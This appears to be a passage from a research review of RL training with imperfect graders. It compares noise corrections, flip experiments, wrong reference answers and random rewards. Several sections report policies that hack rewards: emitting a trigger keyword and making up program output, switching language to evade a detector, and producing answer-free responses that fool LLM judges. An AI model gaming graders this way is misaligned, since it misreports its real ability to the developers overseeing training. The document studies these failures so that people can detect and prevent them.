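Cai and colleagues also deliberately gave their corrections the wrong error rates. This barely affected the forward correction. The backward correction did well when the assumed rates were too low but worse when they were too high. If the true rates are 10% and 20% but the correction uses 20% and 30%, it divides by 0.5 instead of 0.7, which makes every update 40% larger than intended.

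### Tests of the corrections

In Cai and colleagues' runs with added random errors, both corrections beat uncorrected training on mathematics and came close to training with perfect rewards. Uncorrected training also damaged other abilities. For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, while the forward correction kept it at 74.2%. The added error rates were 10% and 20%, which together weaken the training signal to 70% of its strength. That wouldn't by itself cause such a large drop in science accuracy, so something else probably went wrong in the uncorrected run.

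The next experiment used the natural errors of a rule-based checker. The table gives average accuracy (%) over six mathematics benchmarks. "Appeals" means that TinyV re-graded some rejected responses and restored the reward for those it accepted.

| Model | Rules only | Rules with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
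| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the rules alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. But when Cai and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of eight attempts was right, the correction did slightly worse than the rules on two of the four models. Appeals without the correction lowered accuracy on three models. If TinyV had mostly restored correct answers, J would have risen and training should have improved, so either many of its acceptances were wrong or the mathematical model leaves out something important.

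El Mansouri and colleagues tested the backward correction mainly with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With one pair of error rates for all questions, their correction only divides the advantages by J. It helped in every setting they report. On GSM8K with random error rates of 10% and 20%, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 69.4% to 71.2%, compared with 74.3% when rewards had no errors. It raised Llama-3.2-1B from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% that model reached without errors.

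They suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. A simpler explanation is that larger updates, or a larger reward relative to the KL penalty, suited this model. Multiplying the perfect rewards by the same factor would test this.

For ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also correct the standard deviation. They calculate the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the amount they expect grader errors to add. In small groups, the result can be negative. With error rates of 5% and 15%, for example, a group with seven acceptances and one rejection has an estimated true variance of −0.008, because one rejection in eight is about what the grader would produce if all the answers were correct. The program replaces a negative estimate with a small positive number before taking the square root. If that number is too small, dividing by its square root gives very large advantages,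 even though the group may contain no wrong answers.

The GRPO tests used Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, once with flipped rewards and twice with real reference-free reward models. The table gives the final accuracy.

| Source of reward | No correction | Reward corrected | Reward and standard deviation corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors of 20% and 10% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
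| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

Standardising cancels a correction made to the reward alone, as El Mansouri and colleagues point out, so the first two columns should describe the same training method. They still treat the middle column as evidence that correcting the reward alone is harmful. Unless the code differs in some other way, the 3.7-point gap between them with Llama3.1-8B-ORM is chance variation between runs. The full correction gained between 2.2 and 2.8 points, less than that gap. It came first in all three rows, which is encouraging, but showing a reliable gain would take repeated runs.

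With Dr. GRPO and the same two reward models, the gains on GSM8K were between 2.3 and 6.7 points. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

### Choosing the best of many samples

A grader can also improve answers without training, by picking one of many responses the model writes to a question. Writing more responses doesn't overcome grader errors here the way more training steps do in Rad and colleagues' model.

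Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and a grader accepts 5% of wrong responses and rejects 15% of correct ones. Of every 100 responses, the grader accepts 17 correct ones and 4 wrong ones, so 81% of the responses it accepts are correct. Picking an accepted response at random, or any response if the grader accepts none, gives an accuracy of 51% with four samples and 79% with sixteen. Taking more samples can't raise accuracy above 81%. Training can, because it raises the share of the model's responses that are correct, and so the share of accepted responses that are correct in the next round.

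J also predicts this limit poorly. This grader has a J of 0.80. With the same J, a grader that never accepts a wrong response would reach 100% with enough samples, while one that accepts every correct response and 20% of wrong ones would stop at 56%.

Some graders give a score instead of a verdict, and the program picks the response with the highest score. Raising the pass mark lowers both the share of wrong responses accepted and the share of correct ones accepted. The ROC curve plots one share against the other.

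Dorner and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *ROC-n-reroll*. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) credits them with showing how the ROC curve governs the trade-off between accuracy and computation, and adds that the range of responses the model can produce also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite the theoretical finding that the curve's shape near zero false positives caps the achievable accuracy.

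With very many samples, the choice is only among responses with the highest scores, so accuracy depends on the share of those that are correct. If the top scores go to 1% of correct responses and 0.1% of wrong ones, a model that is right 20% of the time ends at about 71%. Gupta and Joshi note that measurements with few samples can't predict this limit, because they mostly depend on ordinary scores. *T1* (2025) proves a simpler result for a model that is right half the time. The more wrong responses the grader rejects, the more likely the chosen answer is to be correct.

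### When errors are not random

Suppose that half of a policy's responses are correct, 49% are ordinary mistakes, and 1% are wrong answers in an unusual form that the grader always accepts. The grader rejects all the ordinary mistakes and 20% of the correct responses. The false-positive rate is only 2%, and J is 0.78, so the random model predicts steady learning. But wrong answers in the unusual form always earn a reward of 1, while correct answers earn 0.8 on average, so the policy would maximize its reward by giving only wrong answers in that form.

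Once the ordinary mistakes have disappeared, every remaining wrong response has the unusual form, so the false-positive rate is 100% and J is −0.20. Rad and colleagues allow error rates to change over time but assume that all wrong responses earn the same average reward at any given moment.

Cai and colleagues describe the problem as an extra term in the expected update:

extra bias = covariance, among equally correct responses, between the grader's verdict and the direction of the update

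This covariance is zero if errors are random but nonzero if the grader favours a particular form of answer, and neither correction removes it. The result can be harmless, for example if a policy learns to write 1/3 instead of 12/36.

They tested their corrections with errors that depended on the answer's format. The grader accepted 20% of wrong responses in every format, but rejected 5% of correct responses in some formats and 45% in others. J was therefore at least 0.35 for every format, yet the uncorrected run ended at 17.6%, below the untrained model's 20.3%. The backward correction reached 31.2% and the forward correction 31.9%.

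These results support using the corrections in training, but not the explanation for them. Correct responses received higher rewards on average than wrong ones in every format, so the random-error model does not explain why the uncorrected run ended below its starting point. The corrections also could not remove the dependence on format. They may have improved training because they handle the group average and standard deviation differently.

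Errors can also depend on the question. Suppose J is 0.9 for nine questions in ten, and the tenth has a wrong reference, so the grader rejects every correct answer and accepts the wrong answer that matches the reference. J is −1 for the tenth question, but the average is still 0.71. Training pushes the policy towards the wrong answer on that question, and a backward correction based on the average J makes the push 1.4 times stronger. El Mansouri and colleagues' theory allows different error rates for each question, but their experiments used one pair of error rates for the whole dataset.

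The random model also does not account for errors that cluster by question. If a grader rejects every correct response to 20% of the questions and makes no errors on the rest, the average J is 0.80, and the model predicts somewhat slower learning everywhere. The policy actually learns at full speed on 80% of the questions and gets no signal on the others, however long training continues, so it can improve on those only if what it learns elsewhere carries over.

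## Experiments that add errors to the reward on purpose

To test predictions like these, researchers take a reward they trust and corrupt it at a known rate. They train one model on the true rewards and another on the corrupted ones, then score both with the trusted grader.

### Random flips

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems for two passes through the data, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They treated each program's test results as the truth and flipped verdicts independently of one another. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems at the first attempt. Training without flips raised this to 20.8%.

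Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, each with three tests. The reward was the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, they flipped every test result, from pass to fail or fail to pass, for all 16 rollouts to a problem at once with a given probability. Training without flips raised the average score on 90 validation problems from 48.7% to 89.0%.

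The last column of the table gives the improvement over the untrained model as a share of the improvement without flips.

| Study | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Score after training | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | 73% |
| Rad and colleagues | 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | 40% |
| Rad and colleagues | 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 23% |
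| Plesner and colleagues | 20% | 20% | 0.6 | 88.4% | 99% |
| Plesner and colleagues | 30% | 30% | 0.4 | 87.0% | 95% |
| Plesner and colleagues | 40% | 40% | 0.2 | 80.6% | 79% |

The programming runs of Rad and colleagues kept a share of the gain close to J. The runs of Plesner and colleagues lost only 0.6 points at a flip rate of 20% and 2.0 points at 30%, although the 95% intervals allow for losses of up to 2.9 and 4.2 points. The uncorrected runs of El Mansouri and colleagues on school mathematics fall between these two results. With random error rates of 10% and 20%, Qwen3-0.6B lost 4.9 points and Llama-3.2-1B lost 5.9 points.

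Rad and colleagues also trained with uninformative and misleading rewards. With an uninformative reward (J = 0), accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. With a misleading one (J = −0.1), it fell from 12.8% to 0.16%. Their theory predicts a fall, but judging by the speed of their other runs, their equation implies a loss of about a point at most. They suggest that a failing policy may write longer responses that exceed the length limit, which the training software then scores as zero.

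### Why the losses differ

One of the two programming studies flipped the rewards of whole groups of responses, while the other decided separately for each response whether to flip its reward. At a rate of 10%, the first method affects one group in ten, and the second puts at least one wrong reward in 81% of groups of 16 responses.

Flipping the rewards of a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage, so at a flip rate p the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the true one. If all 16 programs in a group pass every test, a whole-group flip changes all their rewards to zero, so the group still has no differences to learn from. Flipping the reward of only one response in that group would give a correct program an advantage of −3.75. Groups in which every program passes become common once a policy is right most of the time.

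Plesner and colleagues compared four kinds of flip at a rate of 10%. Without flips, Qwen3 8B finished at 88.4%. It finished at 88.3% when they flipped whole groups, 88.1% when they flipped one test's result for the whole group, 86.3% when they flipped individual responses, and 85.2% when they flipped individual test results. This order fits the algebra, though most of these settings had only one or two runs.

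The training budget matters too. Rad and colleagues trained their model on each problem twice, and its accuracy was still rising when training stopped. Plesner and colleagues trained theirs on each problem about 33 times, with the flips redrawn each time. At a flip rate of 30%, fewer than one problem in a hundred would have its rewards reversed on most of those passes, compared with about one in eight at 40%. This may partly explain why the loss in accuracy grows so quickly between the two rates.

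Some of the gain may also have little to do with solving problems. Plesner and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty from any response without a code block and never flip that penalty. Early responses often ran out of space before reaching an answer, so a policy could improve a good deal just by finishing. Even at a flip rate of 50%, when the test results carry no information, the best checkpoints averaged 59.9%, well above the untrained model. Late in training the average had fallen to 35.5%, and runs differed widely.

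The same doubt applies to the best-known claim that training tolerates reward errors. Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with up to 40% of the rewards flipped. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, cite that study as showing a 67% gain on MATH-500, with a loss of only 3% from the noise. If the 67% means percentage points, the model must have started no higher than 33%. Much of the gain could then have come from learning to present answers in a form the checker could read.

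The remaining differences between the studies are harder to separate. El Mansouri and colleagues used much smaller models and included a KL penalty in the training objective, which the programming studies left out. A weak penalty should have little effect, but nobody has varied model size or regularisation alone with enough runs to isolate its effect. Plesner and colleagues at first found a 4-billion-parameter model more tolerant of 40% flips than the 8-billion one (80.4% against 76.9%), but further runs raised the larger model's average to 81.7%.

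It is also unclear whether random false positives do more harm than random false negatives. The two runs with a J of 0.3 suggest that they do. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with 25 combinations of the two error rates, but their program made one random decision per group for each kind of error. When only one kind occurs in a group, all the responses in it get the same reward. Swapping the two rates therefore produces practically the same training signal, so their experiment can't show which kind of error does more harm.

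### References that are wrong every time

Randomly flipped verdicts average out because the next verdict on the same answer is probably right, but a wrong reference produces the same wrong verdict on every pass through the data.

Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that training with wrong references did little harm. They collected answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked as wrong, then trained the same model with those answers as references. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was within 5% of the accuracy it reached with correct references.

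Zhu and Kang read 20 of these supposedly wrong references and found that 8 were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and the original reference gave only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. For example, if the original reference is 1/3 and the checker rejects 12/36, a policy later rewarded for 12/36 is learning from a correct reference. The researchers kept the answers that the checker rejected, so its false negatives went into the dataset.

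To rebuild the data, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each question, then used Math-Verify and a GPT-5 judge to check whether the supposedly wrong references matched any of them. Zhu and Kang removed the questions with matches, about 2,500 or 16.4% of the data, and kept 12,769. They found no mistakes in a final sample of 100 of the judge's decisions, which puts its error rate below about 3%. But 16.4% is well under the 40% in their first sample, a larger gap than chance would usually produce, so the rebuilt set may still contain some correct references.

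Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500 when trained on the rebuilt set than when trained on clean data. On two American mathematics competitions, AIME and AMC, it scored 10.0% and 8.5% lower. The losses grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all of them were. The wrong references worked no better than a reward for putting any answer in a box.

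The wrong answers were easy to learn because they were the model's own common mistakes. The model's average training reward was 149% higher than on clean data. Its responses on AIME were also shorter, at 932 tokens compared with 1,343 with clean data.

The policy trained on wrong references still slightly outscored the untrained model when each had one attempt per question. That makes "destructive" a strong word for these results. With several attempts, the policy scored up to 6.1% below the untrained model, so training had narrowed the range of questions it could solve. Training on random whole numbers as references did much more damage, leaving the policy 6.7% to 27.8% below the untrained model. The few responses that match a random number may be part of the cause, since a single accepted response in a group of 16 gets a very large advantage.

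Zhu and Kang also overstate how much the rebuilt data weakens the earlier claim. They call the claim invalid, but the reported gap on MATH-500 grew from about 5% to 9%. Contamination can explain the increase, although other training details may have differed between the two papers.

Changing the algorithm didn't recover the lost performance. With half the references wrong, five variants of GRPO finished 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data, and none beat ordinary GRPO trained on the same flawed data by more than 2% on every benchmark. One of the five was Cai and colleagues' forward correction. Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates, but these are averages and don't identify which questions have wrong references.

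Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes that people had made in BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases, each with a reference query in SQL. They took 600 training questions, had one person propose corrections and another check them, and found errors in 372 (62%). They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions, and tested them on a separately corrected benchmark. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training with the original references. Because nobody introduced these errors on purpose, this is stronger evidence than the mathematics result for anyone buying or building training data.

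### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues also tried rewards that did not depend on the answer. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models usually gained little or nothing. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the theory predicts no improvement for any of these models.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to habits that Qwen models acquired in pretraining, such as writing out a solution as program code. Training made this habit more frequent, and the habit was associated with correct answers. Random rewards can strengthen a habit because GRPO uses clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Plesner and colleagues derive a related effect for whole-group flips at a rate of 50%. The average update is zero while probabilities stay within the clipping limits,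 but outside them it pushes the policy back towards the limits. Uninformative rewards can therefore move a policy in a consistent direction, though the derivation does not show that accuracy should rise.

A second explanation for the gains from wrong references is that the model learns the answer format. Zhu and Kang found that rewarding a Qwen model for boxing its answers worked at least as well as rewarding it for matching wrong references, which shows how much the model can gain without any information about correctness.

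The third explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu et al., 2025) found that Qwen2.5 could often complete MATH-500 problems from the first part of their text. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards led to steady improvement but random rewards didn't. Random rewards might therefore help a model recall memorised answers, although this wouldn't explain why training on random rewards improves recall. The three explanations can all be partly true, since clipping describes how a habit becomes more common, while format and memorisation describe why scores had room to improve.

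Zhu and Kang included two exams released after the last update to their base model, AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, so the losses they found from wrong references aren't limited to old benchmarks. They also saw a collapse when they used random numbers as references, which causes almost every response to be rejected. Random rewards accept a fixed share of responses, so this collapse doesn't refute the gains reported from them.

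These results make the final score a poor test of a grader. In Shao and colleagues' runs, perfect rewards raised the score only 7.7 points more than random ones did, so every grader from useless to perfect would have to be ranked within that range. A researcher can learn little about the grader from a 20-point gain without also training with a random reward and a format reward. The comparison is more informative if it includes a second family of models and questions written after the models' training data was collected.

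### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors that depend on what the response contains. They used sums of three to six numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate as many of these as needed and check every answer exactly, so the researchers could track the oracle reward (the share of answers that are actually correct) alongside the reward used in training. No question came up twice, and none could have been in a leaked benchmark.

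They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 questions per step and four rollouts for each. In separate runs they added different errors to the exact checker:

- Random errors flip a fixed share of the verdicts on correct answers or on wrong ones.
- Format errors reject correct answers if the response contains a displayed LaTeX formula, or, in another version, if it doesn't.
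- Language errors reject correct answers in English.
- Tolerance errors accept wrong answers that are close enough to the true value.
- Keyword errors accept any response that contains a particular word.

The table shows percentage accuracy on 500 new questions after training. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo scored 16.2% at the same sampling settings.

| Error added | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
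|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects displayed formulas | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9 | 50.8 | Plateau |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
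| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

In a delayed run, the oracle reward lags behind that of the clean run but ends near it. OLMo with random rejections is counted as delayed, although it finished 13.5 points below the clean run. The learning rate declined towards zero over the 500 steps, so a slow run had little chance to catch up at the end.

Systematic false negatives delay training rather than prevent it, because the policy can learn to avoid them. When the grader rejected displayed formulas, the policy stopped writing them and then learned arithmetic as usual. Policies learned even when the grader rejected all correct answers in English, which put the false-negative rate close to 100% at the start. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo filled its responses with repeated English words, which made the language detector misclassify them. Both then improved, after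 a longer delay.

A plateau starts when false positives are easy to get. The sum above equals 79.637, so a grader with a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. With tolerance errors, the false-positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. From then on, all four rollouts in almost every group got the same reward, so their advantages were zero and training no longer pushed the policy toward more exact answers.

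With the two keywords, the effect of the reward error depended heavily on the behaviour that came with it. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" began their responses with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Policies rewarded for "python" wrote program code, which they could not run, and made up its output. One response gave −33.054 as the answer to the sum above.

This collapse contradicts the rule that training succeeds while J is positive. A keyword error only adds acceptances, so it can reduce J to zero but not below. The random-error model doesn't account for this danger because it assumes that all wrong responses earn the same average reward. At the start of training, ordinary working earned a reward about one time in five, while "python" earned one every time.

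The three outcomes held across three random seeds and for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Two other training algorithms gave similar results, though with one of them, a tolerance run that had levelled off began to decline slightly after about step 200. Part of the improvement comes from more consistent sampling. Untrained Qwen already scored 53.3% at a lower sampling temperature, so its rise from 20.6% to plateaus of 64% to 69% overstates how much the model learned.

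### Initial frequency and conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues propose a measure of whether the behaviour around a trigger helps or hurts. They calculate each response's advantage from the true rewards, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger:

conditional advantage = average true advantage of responses containing the trigger

Suppose responses A and B are correct and C and D are wrong, so their true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A phrase in A, B and C has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 3 = +0.33, and a phrase in A, C and D has −0.33. The measure describes a correlation in the untrained model's responses, so the phrase doesn't have to cause the success or failure.

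To test this, they collected the three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of 10,240 responses from untrained OLMo. They then trained a separate policy for each of 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and about 30 with a negative one, using a grader that accepted any response containing that phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
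|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were frequent or rare. A rare phrase spreads with the correct solutions that contain it, until nearly every response includes it and the grader accepts everything.

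For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, how often the policy used the phrase at the start of training determined the outcome. With "Reason step by", which comes from the prompt, the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" disappeared, and training went almost as well as with a perfect grader.

The difference seems to depend on whether the policy learns to use the phrase before it learns to do the sums, since both earn reward. If the phrase occurs independently in each rollout, one that appears in 12.8% of rollouts will appear in about 42% of groups of four, and one that appears in 5.9% will appear in about 22%. The rarer phrase therefore has fewer chances to be reinforced before the policy learns to do the sums. Once most ordinary answers are correct, using the phrase earns little extra reward.

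These two quantities explain the runs well, but even the triggers described as rare appeared in at least one response in twenty, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a trigger that appears once in ten thousand responses. Measuring conditional advantage also requires true labels and a known trigger, and a developer who had both could fix the grader instead.

The outcome depends on the policy as well as the grader. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so the same faulty grader did not harm it. Tolerance errors made the model collapse at every setting except the tightest, one part in ten thousand. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding closeness taught it nothing.

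### When a lower error rate does more harm

Egashira and colleagues halved the range of tolerated answers, so that the grader accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true value. At the start of training, this grader accepted fewer wrong answers than the one that tolerated errors on both sides, but it produced worse policies. The effect was especially strong with OLMo, where training collapsed instead of levelling off.

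With a symmetric 10% tolerance, a policy that makes small mistakes does best by aiming at the true value, here 79.637, because it is in the middle of the accepted range. If the grader accepts only values from 79.637 to 87.6, a policy that aims at the true value and misses slightly will fall below the range about half the time. Aiming near the new middle, about 83.6, is safer, so training rewards a consistent overestimate.

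Errors also do less harm if the trigger doesn't always work. When "python" earned an undeserved reward 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy first fell, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the trigger and training was close to normal. Once a policy has learned to do the sums, it earns nearly full reward by answering correctly, which is more than it gets from a trigger that works half the time.

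Some features of a response are hard for a policy to exploit even when the grader always rewards them. Egashira and colleagues tried a grader that accepted any response whose length fell within a set range. The false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and training was only delayed. The effect was worse for a range around 300 tokens, because response lengths settle there even in training without added errors.

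Combining two errors can help or hurt training. Egashira and colleagues paired the reward for "Certainly" with a rule that rejected all responses in English. Qwen answered in Chinese, which kept it from using the English word, and its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same two errors.

### How often a trusted grader has to step in

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty grader with the exact one at regular intervals. When they used the exact grader on one step in ten, errors that had caused a plateau mostly just delayed learning. For "python", one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the exact grader on every second step.

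In most of these runs the policy kept using the trigger, and the faulty grader's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. The policy learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. Because the faulty grader then accepted every response, all advantages in its steps were zero. Those steps neither harmed nor helped training, and the policy learned only from the steps with the exact grader.

The savings from using trusted verdicts on only some steps depend on how often the error makes them necessary. If a trusted verdict costs 20 times as much as a cheap one, using it on every tenth step costs about 15% as much as using it throughout, and using it on every second step costs just over half as much. A developer can't know in advance which schedule is enough, because the initial false-positive rate doesn't show whether an error will cause a plateau or a collapse. Occasional trusted verdicts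 would at least reveal when the oracle reward is falling while the training reward rises.

### Disagreements that the type of error explains

Lv and colleagues found that randomly flipping 40% of rewards did little harm, while Zhu and Kang found that much smaller shares of wrong references hurt performance. These findings can both be right, because random flips average out over repeated passes but errors from wrong references don't.

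The keyword "python" drove accuracy on new questions to zero, but wrong references did not, even when every reference was wrong. A keyword works on every question, while the wrong answers to different questions had little in common. A policy that learned those answers therefore had no general trick to use on new questions.

Rad and colleagues predict that grading errors change the speed of training but not its final result. Egashira and colleagues confirm this for random flips, where it holds reasonably well, but it fails when a policy can raise the false-positive rate through its own behaviour. False negatives are less dangerous than false positives only if the policy can write the answer in another way that the grader accepts.

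Other disagreements remain. Cai and colleagues' grader rejected correct answers at rates that depended on their format, and accuracy ended below that of the untrained model. Egashira and colleagues' findings suggest that such errors would only delay learning. Random flips at similar rates lower accuracy by anywhere from less than one point to about six, and no experiment has separated the effects of model, budget and flip structure. The type of error also doesn't explain the gains from random rewards, since those rewards contain no information about correctness. The explanation has to come from the model, the algorithm or the benchmark.

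## Training runs with real graders

DeepSeek and ByteDance used different kinds of grader to train the reasoning models they released in the first half of 2025. According to Yan and colleagues, DeepSeek trained R1 with rule-based rewards to prevent reward hacking, while ByteDance trained Seed1.5-Thinking with model-based graders to get more precise and robust rewards.

Rule-based graders have stayed common since then, partly because many researchers assume that a policy can't exploit them. Gupta and Joshi note that one paper, PRIME, calls exact match unhackable. NVIDIA's and Hugging Face's training libraries both offer rule-based rewards for mathematics. Zhang (2026) notes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that some recent projects still base the reward for programming on the share of MBPP tests passed, without checking whether those tests are good enough.

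### Rules alone, or rules with a second grader

Huang and colleagues compared graders by training the Qwen2.5-7B base model on the DeepScaleR mathematics dataset. They used GRPO with 1,024 questions per batch, eight rollouts per question and no KL penalty. Each run took about three days on 32 H100 GPUs.

One run used only Math-Verify to determine the reward. Another used a hybrid grader, in which R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general reasoning model, rechecked the answers Math-Verify rejected. The table gives percentage accuracy at each run's best checkpoint.

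| Benchmark | Untrained | Math-Verify alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 37.5 | 41.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.3 | 15.3 | 20.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 36.9 | 62.3 | 64.1 |
| Average | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 |

Training with the hybrid grader raised the average score by 2.3 points over the rule-based grader and took 25.7% longer. Huang and colleagues report that the gap persisted as training went on, so training longer with the rule-based grader would not have closed it. Nearly two-thirds of the gain comes from Minerva Math and AIME 2024. AIME has only 30 questions, so the 5.1-point gain on it amounts to about one and a half questions, though the team sampled each question 32 times.

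The gain is larger than the graders' error rates would suggest. Math-Verify accepts 93.5% of correct DeepScaleR answers, and the hybrid accepts 96.8%. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, policies kept a share of the possible gain close to Youden's J. By that rule, the hybrid's extra acceptances should add about half a point. Math-Verify's rules may do more harm than their average error rate implies because they fail repeatedly on the same questions, and the policy then learns nothing from those questions. The error rates were also measured on a much stronger model's answers, and the policy's own answers may be harder or easier to grade. Chance could also explain the difference, since Huang and colleagues report one run per grader.

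They repeated the comparison on two other datasets, this time with general-verifier as the second grader. On Skywork-OR1, a harder mathematics set, the average score rose from 58.7 with rules alone to 60.6 with both graders, but the Minerva Math score fell by 3.3 points.

On WebInstruct-Verified, a set of general-science questions, Math-Verify accepts only 47% of correct answers. Training with it raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, from 36.4% to 41.4%, while training with the hybrid raised it to 45.0%. Math-Verify thus produced a little over half of the hybrid's improvement, about what one would expect from its recall. But the two runs differ by only seven of 198 questions, so this agreement could easily be a coincidence.

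### A better classifier that trained a worse policy

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the second grader by fine-tuning R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to verify answers. They took 1,000 DeepScaleR questions, collected eight responses to each from a 32-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4o label them. The small model graded the same responses several times, and they kept the verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o, which gave them about 20,000 training examples.

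The resulting model, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, was a better classifier than the model it came from. Among answers that Math-Verify had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. However, it did worse as a source of rewards. The table compares four runs on DeepScaleR.

| Second grader after Math-Verify | Correct answers accepted before training | Best average score |
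|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 55.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, not fine-tuned | 96.8% | 57.3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, fine-tuned | 97.3% | 55.6 |
| general-verifier, fine-tuned | 98.7% | 57.0 |

The best checkpoint's results also don't show how much the policy had deteriorated by the end of the run with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. Huang and colleagues tracked the oracle reward by having GPT-4o grade the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint. Around step 450, the training reward jumped but the oracle reward did not. By the end of the run, both the oracle reward and benchmark accuracy had collapsed.

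The same verifier failed on the other two datasets. On Skywork-OR1, the two rewards diverged at step 400, and the best average was 55.5, 3.2 points below what the rules alone achieved. On the science questions, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and GPQA-Diamond accuracy ended slightly below the untrained model's.

LLM judges can accept responses that contain no answer, and policies have learned to produce such responses during training. A fixed test of ordinary answers doesn't measure this weakness. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers like these trained the verifier to recognise more equivalent forms, but not to reject responses without an answer.

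GRPO then amplifies the weakness, because it gives a large advantage to a response that is the only one accepted in its group. An empty response that the grader wrongly accepts may work on thousands of questions, while a correct answer helps with only one. The empty response can spread before the policy has learned to solve the problems, as the keyword "python" did in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues.

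Huang and colleagues also measured how often each grader accepts such responses. On average across the six categories in their main results, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted 22%, and the same model before fine-tuning accepted 18%. This small difference doesn't explain why only the fine-tuned version failed. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find the responses that would fool the original model. The averages can also hide an important difference, because a policy can learn one response that fools a grader on almost every question much more easily than several that each work occasionally.

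Fine-tuning a generative verifier doesn't always ruin training. The general-verifier model is also fine-tuned and writes out its reasoning, and it accepted 14% of the responses without an answer. Yet the best checkpoints trained with it beat those trained with the rules on all three datasets.

Chance may partly explain why training collapsed with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B but not with its untuned parent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the same judge led to collapse in five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed. If every run had an even chance of collapsing, one run with each of two equally vulnerable graders would produce exactly one collapse half the time. But R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B failed on all three datasets, so the verifier itself was probably at fault. The evidence that its untuned parent is safe comes from a single run.

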